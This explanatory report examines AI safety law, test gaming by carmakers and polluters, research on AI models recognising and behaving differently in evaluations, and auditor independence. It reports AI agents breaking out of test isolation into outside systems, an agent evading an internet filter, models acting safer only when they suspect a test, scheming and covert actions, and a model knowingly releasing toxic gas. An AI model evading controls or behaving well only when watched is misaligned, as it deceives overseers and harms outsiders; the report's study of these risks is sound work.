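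A company may neglect unlisted dangers to work on the listed ones, as in the multitask model, though better monitoring of an AI model could catch both. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies learn to satisfy regulatory categories while harm moves to areas with weaker monitoring. His argument rests on a general theory of complex systems, so it gives a reason to look for this displacement but doesn't estimate its size.

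### Models used inside the company

An AI developer has a working model long before release. It trains the model for weeks or months, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results, and tests it along the way. Its staff may then use the model to write software or do research while the public has no access. Some companies may never release their most capable model.

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test just before release comes too late to prevent some harms. Before then, a thief could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could do harm through the company's own computers. METR proposed testing earlier and telling outsiders more about models in development. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, added in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use its best model to speed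 up its own AI research. Each new model would then help build the next, and governments might know only about the older ones on sale.

A release test can even lengthen the time a model spends in-house, which can add more risk than the test removes. The following example uses invented numbers because nobody has published real ones. It assumes that a model normally spends four months in internal use, and that releasing it adds 10 units of risk, or 6 if a compulsory test leads the company to fix some faults. The test takes two more months, during which staff keep using the model. If each month of internal use creates 1 unit of risk, the test lowers total risk from 14 units to 12. If each month creates 3 units, the test raises total risk from 22 units to 24. The break-even point is 2 units a month.

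SB 53 covers internal use, but mainly through confidential reports. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to use a model extensively in-house. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the state office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The Assembly committee notes that late amendments removed these assessments from SB 53's public disclosure requirements. Neither state requires the company to pass an official test before its staff start using a model.

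One New York duty starts earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Code of Practice goes further by asking signatories to assess risk throughout development, with simpler tests at chosen points during training.

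### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed the same summer that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

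These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its release, a risk that was still largely theoretical when METR and Apollo Research warned of it. They do not show that any mandate shifted risk to the period before release, because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models for dangerous abilities before any of these laws applied, and models have to be trained with or without a law. But the incidents suggest that requiring more tests will create more risk during testing unless evaluators also contain the models better.

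Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. It covers stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which has to be enormous. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can easily fall outside this definition.

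Earlier versions of both laws defined incidents more widely. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The superseded version of New York's law would have covered events that only suggested a model could cause critical harm, and Mondaq gives a failure of technical controls as an example.

Federal agencies have since proposed a broader definition of an incident. In October 2026, the NSA and two other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can count even if nobody is hurt, and the practices also cover near misses. Under the practices,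 developers should expect agents to find and exploit gaps in their controls, and should begin or resume a run only when their leadership is satisfied with the precautions. The practices, including notifying the government, are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The largest American developers also made promises about internal controls in a voluntary accord with the White House. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They were also to announce by the end of 2026 how they would keep models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways.

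### What is known about the effects so far

No published study appears to compare developers' tests, release dates or internal use before and after these laws, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the RAISE Act had not taken effect by the end of that year. California's first official report on incidents is due in January 2027 and New York's in January 2028, and both will give incident figures as anonymous totals. The summaries of risk from internal use could help researchers study whether the laws move risk out of sight, but they are exempt from public records laws.

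Supporters see the lack of evidence as a reason for laws like SB 53. These laws follow an approach called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out before lawmakers finished the bill. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. Under SB 53, companies use their expertise to design safety practices and must disclose evidence about them, which lawmakers can use to write stricter laws later. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, so they know the field well but are not all disinterested.

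The evidence on gaming partly supports this defence. A company can't train a model to reach a pass mark that doesn't exist, and a law that names no benchmark doesn't become outdated when a benchmark fails, as SWE-bench Verified did.

Critics argue that lawmakers gave up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The law provides few means of verification. A company's framework must describe its approach to outside evaluators, but SB 53 does not require the company to hire any, and it gives no state office the power to test a model. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but late amendments excluded contractors.

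Ziosi and colleagues agree that California needs to go beyond SB 53, with better evaluation and fuller incident reports. The state published recommendations for further safety laws in November 2026, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would bring AI development as well as deployment under federal oversight.

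Even a wider duty to report incidents would depend on developers noticing them. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage in August 2026.

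## Behaviour that changes while the test is running

A fairly scored test can still mislead if the subject behaves differently afterwards. This can happen only when something distinguishes the test from ordinary use, such as a fixed procedure or a published date. Researchers have measured the difference for cars and air pollution by using separate instruments outside the test, but they are still working out how to measure it for AI models.

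### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

For decades, regulators approved new cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory, using a pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official test. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software weakened them in ordinary driving. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

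The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, uncovered this without looking for fraud. It expected diesel cars built for the strict American limits to be clean on the road and hoped to show them to Europe as an example. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to check, and in 2013 they fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on public roads, mostly in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the roller test in a California state laboratory, so broken emission controls could not explain the results.

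The researchers published these figures in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

The economists Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt later used the spread of these cars across the United States to estimate the harm. They estimated that a 10% increase in car exhaust from the cheating raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children by 8.0%.

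In Europe, the gap extended well beyond Volkswagen. In 2014, the ICCT reported that 15 new diesel cars measured on the road emitted, on average, about seven times the latest European limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. This does not prove that every manufacturer used illegal software, because a company can also design a car to pass a known test without installing a device that detects the test.

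The European Union had begun preparing a road test before the scandal, and the test became binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The car carries portable equipment that measures its emissions during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the country and on the motorway. To allow for measurement error and give manufacturers time to adapt, the rules at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. That was still less than a third of the earlier average. Measurements of passing traffic have since found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from older ones. The test covers only a known range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so manufacturers can still tell which conditions fall outside it. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already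 on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

Some American air monitors collect particles only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. A city whose monitors record too much pollution can face costly federal requirements. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to check whether the air was equally clean on the other five days.

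The satellite measures how much the particles in the air weaken sunlight, whether or not a monitor on the ground is running. Zou compared the same monitored areas on days with and without sampling and found that particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on sampling days. Lighter weekend traffic can't explain the difference, because over time the six-day cycle falls equally often on every day of the week. The gap was larger when pollution was high and the city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that they helped coordinate the reductions.

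The gap is far smaller than Volkswagen's. Volkswagen controlled the software in every car, while a city's pollution comes from thousands of drivers and factories that no single office controls. If pollution is 100 on an unmonitored day and 98.4 on a monitored one, the true average is about 99.7, so the official figure is about 1.3% too low. An error this small matters mainly for cities close to the legal limit.

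Zou attributes the gap to lower pollution on monitored days rather than to polluters emitting more on other days to catch up. If that is right, the schedule made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, and the official figures exaggerated a real but brief improvement.

### Rated and real fuel use

European cars also used more fuel on the road than in the official test. According to the ICCT, new cars' real fuel use was about 8% above the official rating in 2001 and about 39% above it in 2017.

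A widening gap between rated and real fuel use can make progress look larger than it is. If the rating of an average new car falls from 7 to 5 litres per 100 kilometres while the gap grows from 10% to 40%, real use falls from 7.7 litres to 7. The rating has improved by 29% and real fuel use by 9%, so about two-thirds of the apparent saving is score inflation.

Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used Dutch drivers' fuel purchases to measure the gap between cars' official and actual fuel consumption. The gap rose sharply after the European Union limited the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Buyers who believe the ratings may choose cars that use more fuel than they expect. But improving a test result costs a manufacturer less than building a better engine, and competition passes part of the saving on to buyers.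 In their simulations, the lower prices usually outweighed the buyers' mistakes, so buyers gained overall even when they believed misleading ratings. However, the limits were meant to reduce carbon emissions, and buyers' savings do not make up for the lost reductions.

Europe replaced the laboratory test with a more demanding one from 2017 and later required new cars to carry fuel meters. The European Commission published the first results in 2024. For cars registered in 2021, real emissions were about 24% above the rating for petrol cars and 18% above it for diesels. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their rating, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the official test method assumed, so this gap could arise without manufacturers hiding anything.

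### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would with ordinary users. Exploiting the scoring procedure makes a score inaccurate, but this model's score can accurately describe its behaviour in the test and still not reflect its behaviour with ordinary users.

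The simplest way to measure a model's ability to recognise tests is to show it transcripts of conversations and ask which ones come from tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use for *EvalDetectBench*. Twelve models read each transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a real need for the answer. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

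The researchers then calculated how often a random test transcript would score higher than a random transcript of ordinary use. A model that guesses would score 50%. The 12 models ranged from 76% to 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

These figures depend partly on how researchers ask and what they show the model. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, which lowered some results by up to 8 percentage points. All the models tended to rate ordinary conversations generated by Anthropic's models as more natural than those generated by Google's or OpenAI's, whatever the task. In one experiment, differences between the generating models accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

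A model may also recognise the format of a test rather than its purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models whose weights are public. On ordinary transcripts, 24 of them did better than chance, and the best ranked 71% of pairs correctly. When the prompts were changed so that tests could look casual and ordinary requests could look like benchmark questions, the best result dropped to 62%. Several models that had done well fell to about chance, because they had mostly been recognising the layout. Recognising the layout may be enough to change a model's behaviour in a typical test, but it would not help the model recognise a test that looks like ordinary work.

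A model may not think about tests unprompted, even if it always recognises them when asked. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that models answer the question honestly, which nobody has checked.

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for spontaneous recognition that it is being tested. Another AI model usually reads the reasoning and flags remarks such as a suspicion that the situation is artificial. This method misses any recognition that the tested model does not write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

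| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned the test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The answers to the direct question suggest that the newer model recognised tests more often than the older one, even though it spontaneously remarked on them less often.

A third method is to check a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for signs that it recognises a test. Researchers give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a real user or an evaluator, and calculate the average difference in activations. They can then use this difference to check whether the activations for a new prompt are closer to those for the evaluator prompts or the user prompts.

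Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied this to six models with public weights. In at least some layers of every model, the activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. But they barely predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, little better than for random directions in the activations. This may be partly because the models rarely mentioned tests, since at least 94% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the evaluator side in four of the models, three mentioned tests more.

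Donnelly and colleagues checked such methods more directly by building a research model that marks its answer with a symbol when it takes a prompt for a test. None of the three families of method they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues. Anthropic has used another technique, which translates activations into words. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this technique found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark described earlier, and in under 1% of real conversations. The difference is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether the model recognised any particular test.

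### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compares episodes with and without signs that the model suspected a test. The benchmark has 11 tasks in which a seemingly harmless instruction leads to harm because of something in the scene, such as a request to put down a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. Six models faced these tasks in settings ranging from a chat question to control of a simulated robot arm. An AI classifier checked the models' reasoning, where it was visible, for signs of suspicion.

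DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes with signs of test awareness and in 39% of those without. The two other models with public weights also acted unsafely less often in episodes with such signs. If awareness caused the difference, tests would make these models look safer than they are.

But the study did not control when the models became suspicious, so something else, such as the type of episode, may have produced both the suspicion and the safer behaviour. Across the models, signs of awareness appeared in 19% of the episodes that called for a single answer and in 6% of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step. The single-answer episodes were also safer, with unsafe actions in 21% of them compared with 43% of the others. The following invented figures show how such differences can link awareness to safer behaviour even when awareness has no effect.

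| Unsafe episodes | With signs of awareness | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Robot control | 7 of 10 (70%) | 133 of 190 (70%) |
| Both together | 27 of 110 (25%) | 193 of 490 (39%) |

Within each setting, the model is equally safe whether or not it suspects a test. The combined figures differ by 14 points only because the model suspects a test mostly in the safer setting. An obvious hazard could create a similarly misleading gap within a single setting, because it makes the model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

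Alt notes that awareness of being tested does not seem to affect the outcome systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected that it was in a simulated test, considered that refusing might be correct, and decided that it was probably meant to follow the instruction. It then mixed two chemicals that it knew would release a toxic gas.

Experiments can show whether awareness of being tested causes a model to behave differently if they vary that awareness and keep the task the same. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took covert actions more often when reasoning about being tested was suppressed and less often when it was added. This is good evidence that awareness can make a model look safer. They also found that training against scheming reduced covert actions but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have been limited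 to tests.

Other experiments found a much smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026) reports that adding remarks about testing to the reasoning of models with public weights, or removing such remarks, had at most a small effect on the models' answers. Both results can be true because the experiments used different models and looked at different behaviour. A model also has more to gain from hiding a covert action than from changing its answer to an ordinary question. And a model may still recognise a test after a remark about it is deleted, in which case the experiment would underestimate the effect.

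Nayan and colleagues kept harmful requests the same and changed only what they told the model about the situation. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better in tests. But it was even lower, at 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt suggested that the answer mattered. Telling them that the situation was hypothetical made some of them less careful, and one model's compliance rose by about 30 percentage points.

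A test that looks artificial could therefore make a model seem either safer or more dangerous than it is in use. Nayan and colleagues also compared several measures of recognition, behaviour and how easily researchers could change that behaviour from inside the model. Only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, the one between how well a model recognised tests and how it responded to the different descriptions. If a model scores high at recognising tests, evaluators therefore have a reason to check whether its behaviour changes, but they can't use the score to calculate by how much.

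### What a test result allows an evaluator to claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to measure the change in behaviour itself, whatever its cause. They define the evaluation differential as

*ED* = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>,

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is how often a model does something under test-like conditions and *P*<sub>D</sub> is how often it does the same thing in ordinary use, on the same tasks. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%. The model has passed, but the claim is false.

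More testing of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose one model always refuses dangerous requests in test-like conditions and never refuses them in ordinary use, while another refuses half of them in both. An evaluator who tests equally in both conditions and reports only the average scores both models at 50%. The difference shows only if the evaluator reports the results for each condition separately.

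A difference between how a model behaves in tests and elsewhere affects some claims more than others. A model that carries out a cyberattack during a test has shown that it can, however it behaves elsewhere. A claim that a model rarely deceives people is weaker, because it assumes that the rate in the test applies elsewhere. Claims that a bad behaviour stays below a limit are the most vulnerable when a model can suppress that behaviour during a test.

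The hard part of measuring the differential is finding out how the model behaves in ordinary use. The researchers at West Virginia University could drive the same car on the road and compare its emissions with a legal limit. An AI evaluator has to imitate ordinary use, and the imitation may look like a test to the model. Some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would label claims based on them undetermined.

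In early 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, early access to Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments and did not issue a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Heidari and colleagues cite the episode as a practical consequence of evaluation awareness. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, objects that the card treats it as a minor procedural matter when it should have caused alarm.

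Apollo's decision shows that an evaluator can run its tests and still have no result to report. It does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 was unsafe, or that its behaviour in the tests was insincere. A law that requires an outside assessment would have to state whether the developer may release the model when the assessment produces no result. If release were allowed, the requirement would not stop a model that recognises every test, but a ban would give developers a reason to train models to stop mentioning tests, which would make the problem harder to see without solving it.

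Models may stop mentioning tests even without such pressure. The same system card reports that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often recognise them silently. The commentator Zvi, who quotes this passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*, expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention them less, partly because it will be too obvious to them that they are being tested to need saying. He agreed with Anthropic that the effect on the results was still small. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports improvement on most alignment measures, but also "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

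### Whose gaming this is

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, and the company deceived regulators about it. An AI developer could similarly train a model to behave well only in tests, but a model may also end up that way without anyone intending it. If most of the examples of good behaviour used to train a model resemble test questions, the model may learn to behave well mainly on prompts like those.

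*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. Researchers led by MacDiarmid studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways. After additional safety training with chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The training was meant to correct the model, but it improved the test results much more than the behaviour.

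The robot tasks in Alt's benchmark may be another example. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 2% of chat episodes and in 80% of episodes where it controlled the simulated robot, although it had the same information about the hazard in both. The three models without public weights showed no such increase. Alt suggests that safety training covers conversations much better than robot control, and that those three models may have had broader training. A chat-based safety test would have missed most of the unsafe behaviour even if the model had never suspected it was being tested.

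Kaplan's own experiment found that a model's behaviour could depend on whether it reasoned before answering. He trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and asked it questions about other subjects. When the model could reason first, its answers looked normal even if three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened as the share of harmful advice rose. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide part of the change, which is hard to explain as a deliberate strategy. Kaplan also found no sign that the questions most like tests gave different results. Businesses often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so they may use a model in a form that nobody tested.

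A developer can be at fault even if it did not intend its model to behave differently in tests. It may know that its safety training resembles the required test and release the model without checking anything else. It may also train several versions and keep the one with the best test results, which favours versions that behave well only in tests. This can happen without any employee wanting it, and investigators would find nothing like the software Volkswagen used to detect emissions tests.

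Penalties that depend on intent would miss most of these cases. A developer that honestly reports its test results has made no false statement, even if the model behaves worse in use. American emission rules partly avoid this problem by defining a defeat device as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine. Regulators can apply this definition without proving why an engineer installed the device, although the criminal case, in which Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, required evidence of deception.

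A similar rule for AI would hold a developer responsible for a large difference between tested and ordinary behaviour, whatever its cause. Regulators would need a much better way to measure that difference than they have now. They would also have to be more lenient with developers that find and report a difference themselves, because otherwise companies would be safest not looking for one.

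## Who chooses and pays the assessor

Even a good test can give a wrong result if the assessor depends on the goodwill of the company being tested. In many industries, that company chooses the assessor, pays the fee and receives the report, so an assessor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. Financial audits usually work this way, as do many checks on food safety, environmental management and carbon offsets.

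### How shopping for an assessor lowers strictness

This pressure can lead an assessor to lie, but competition can lower standards even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a factory emits 105 units of a pollutant and the limit is 100. Assessors use slightly different but defensible methods, so their results vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 10. An assessor picked at random has about a 31% chance of finding the factory within the limit. If the factory can choose among five assessors and knows roughly what each would find, the chance that at least one would pass it is about 84%.

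All five assessors would report exactly what they measured, yet the factory would usually pass. Over time, assessors with lenient methods take customers from those with strict ones. An assessor can also attract customers by charging less and taking fewer samples, or by accepting the company's word on judgement calls.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the idea that fees influence ratings, although companies that bring in a lot of business may also differ in other ways.

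Assessors may also become biased without thinking about fees. Max Bazerman and colleagues have suggested that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that were the whole problem, changing how auditors are paid would make little difference. Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of such a change in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

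### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

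The system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. A factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

Judging by the prices, auditors often seem to have skipped the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

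Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The other half kept the old arrangement. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
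- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### What auditors reported and what factories emitted

Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system. This let the researchers compare both groups' audits with independent measurements. The following figures are for particles in chimney gas. The legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

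| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particle limit, but independent readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The audit readings cluster just below the limit, much like the spike in English emergency departments just before four hours, though there patients really did leave sooner. In Gujarat, factories cutting emissions just enough to pass can't be the main explanation, because the independent readings show no similar cluster. Those readings also include more very low values than the audits do, so some clean factories looked dirtier on paper than they were. Writing down a number just under the limit was probably cheaper than measuring.

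Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform reduced this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported violations more often at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on better auditors joining the scheme. This also shows that changing incentives could largely overcome any psychological ties auditors had to their clients.

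The factories in the reformed group then polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers arranged pollution measurements at 408 factories across both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution fell most, by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimated difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

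Honest measurement lowered emissions because the regulator acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the factories. It kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and the dirtiest factories cut their emissions the most. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, so judging the reform only by how many factories complied would have missed most of its benefit.

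Factories in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters just for the visit, much as American cities had cleaner air on days when monitors were running. But the fall in pollution was still present six months after the last visit, which is hard to explain this way. The volume of waste water did not change, so the lower concentrations meant that less pollution left the factories. However, the researchers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, so they would have missed harm that moved elsewhere, such as a factory dumping more solid waste.

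Each reformed factory received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and pay for accuracy. The timing gives a hint about the effect of pay for accuracy. When it began, pollution in the reformed group's audit reports jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, although true pollution was probably falling. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because something else could have changed at the same time.

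Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to expect that some parts of the reform would do little alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements, and if the fee were high but nobody checked the auditors' work, factories could still pay them secretly. A government that copies only one part of the reform can't assume it will get the same result.

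### What AI evaluators may see and publish

AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Only the developer can give them an unreleased model, its written reasoning or the records of how the company trained it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does give an evaluator more access, it usually signs a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

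Evaluators themselves have described the effect of this dependence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member, as saying that evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

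Free help can create a similar dependence. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in computing credits for its inquiry into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Without them, its investigation might have been much smaller.

These accounts are good evidence that evaluators feel pressure, but they don't identify any finding that an evaluator softened. METR also published details of the Hugging Face attack that were unflattering to OpenAI. In Gujarat, repeat readings showed how far auditors' reports were from the truth. Measuring the same thing for AI would require a second evaluator with equal access to the same model.

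Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, similar to the central pool in Gujarat. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Even if developers no longer paid evaluators directly, they could still deny an evaluator access the next time. A payment pool would work better if the law also guaranteed access.

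In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that addresses some of this. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as the company's own safety staff. With several groups, a company would gain less by excluding the most critical one, and outsiders could compare the groups' findings.

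Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. They also propose four levels of assurance that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Even a completely independent evaluator would therefore have to take some of the company's claims on trust.

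### California's two laws on AI auditors

An earlier version of SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Lawmakers dropped the requirement to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

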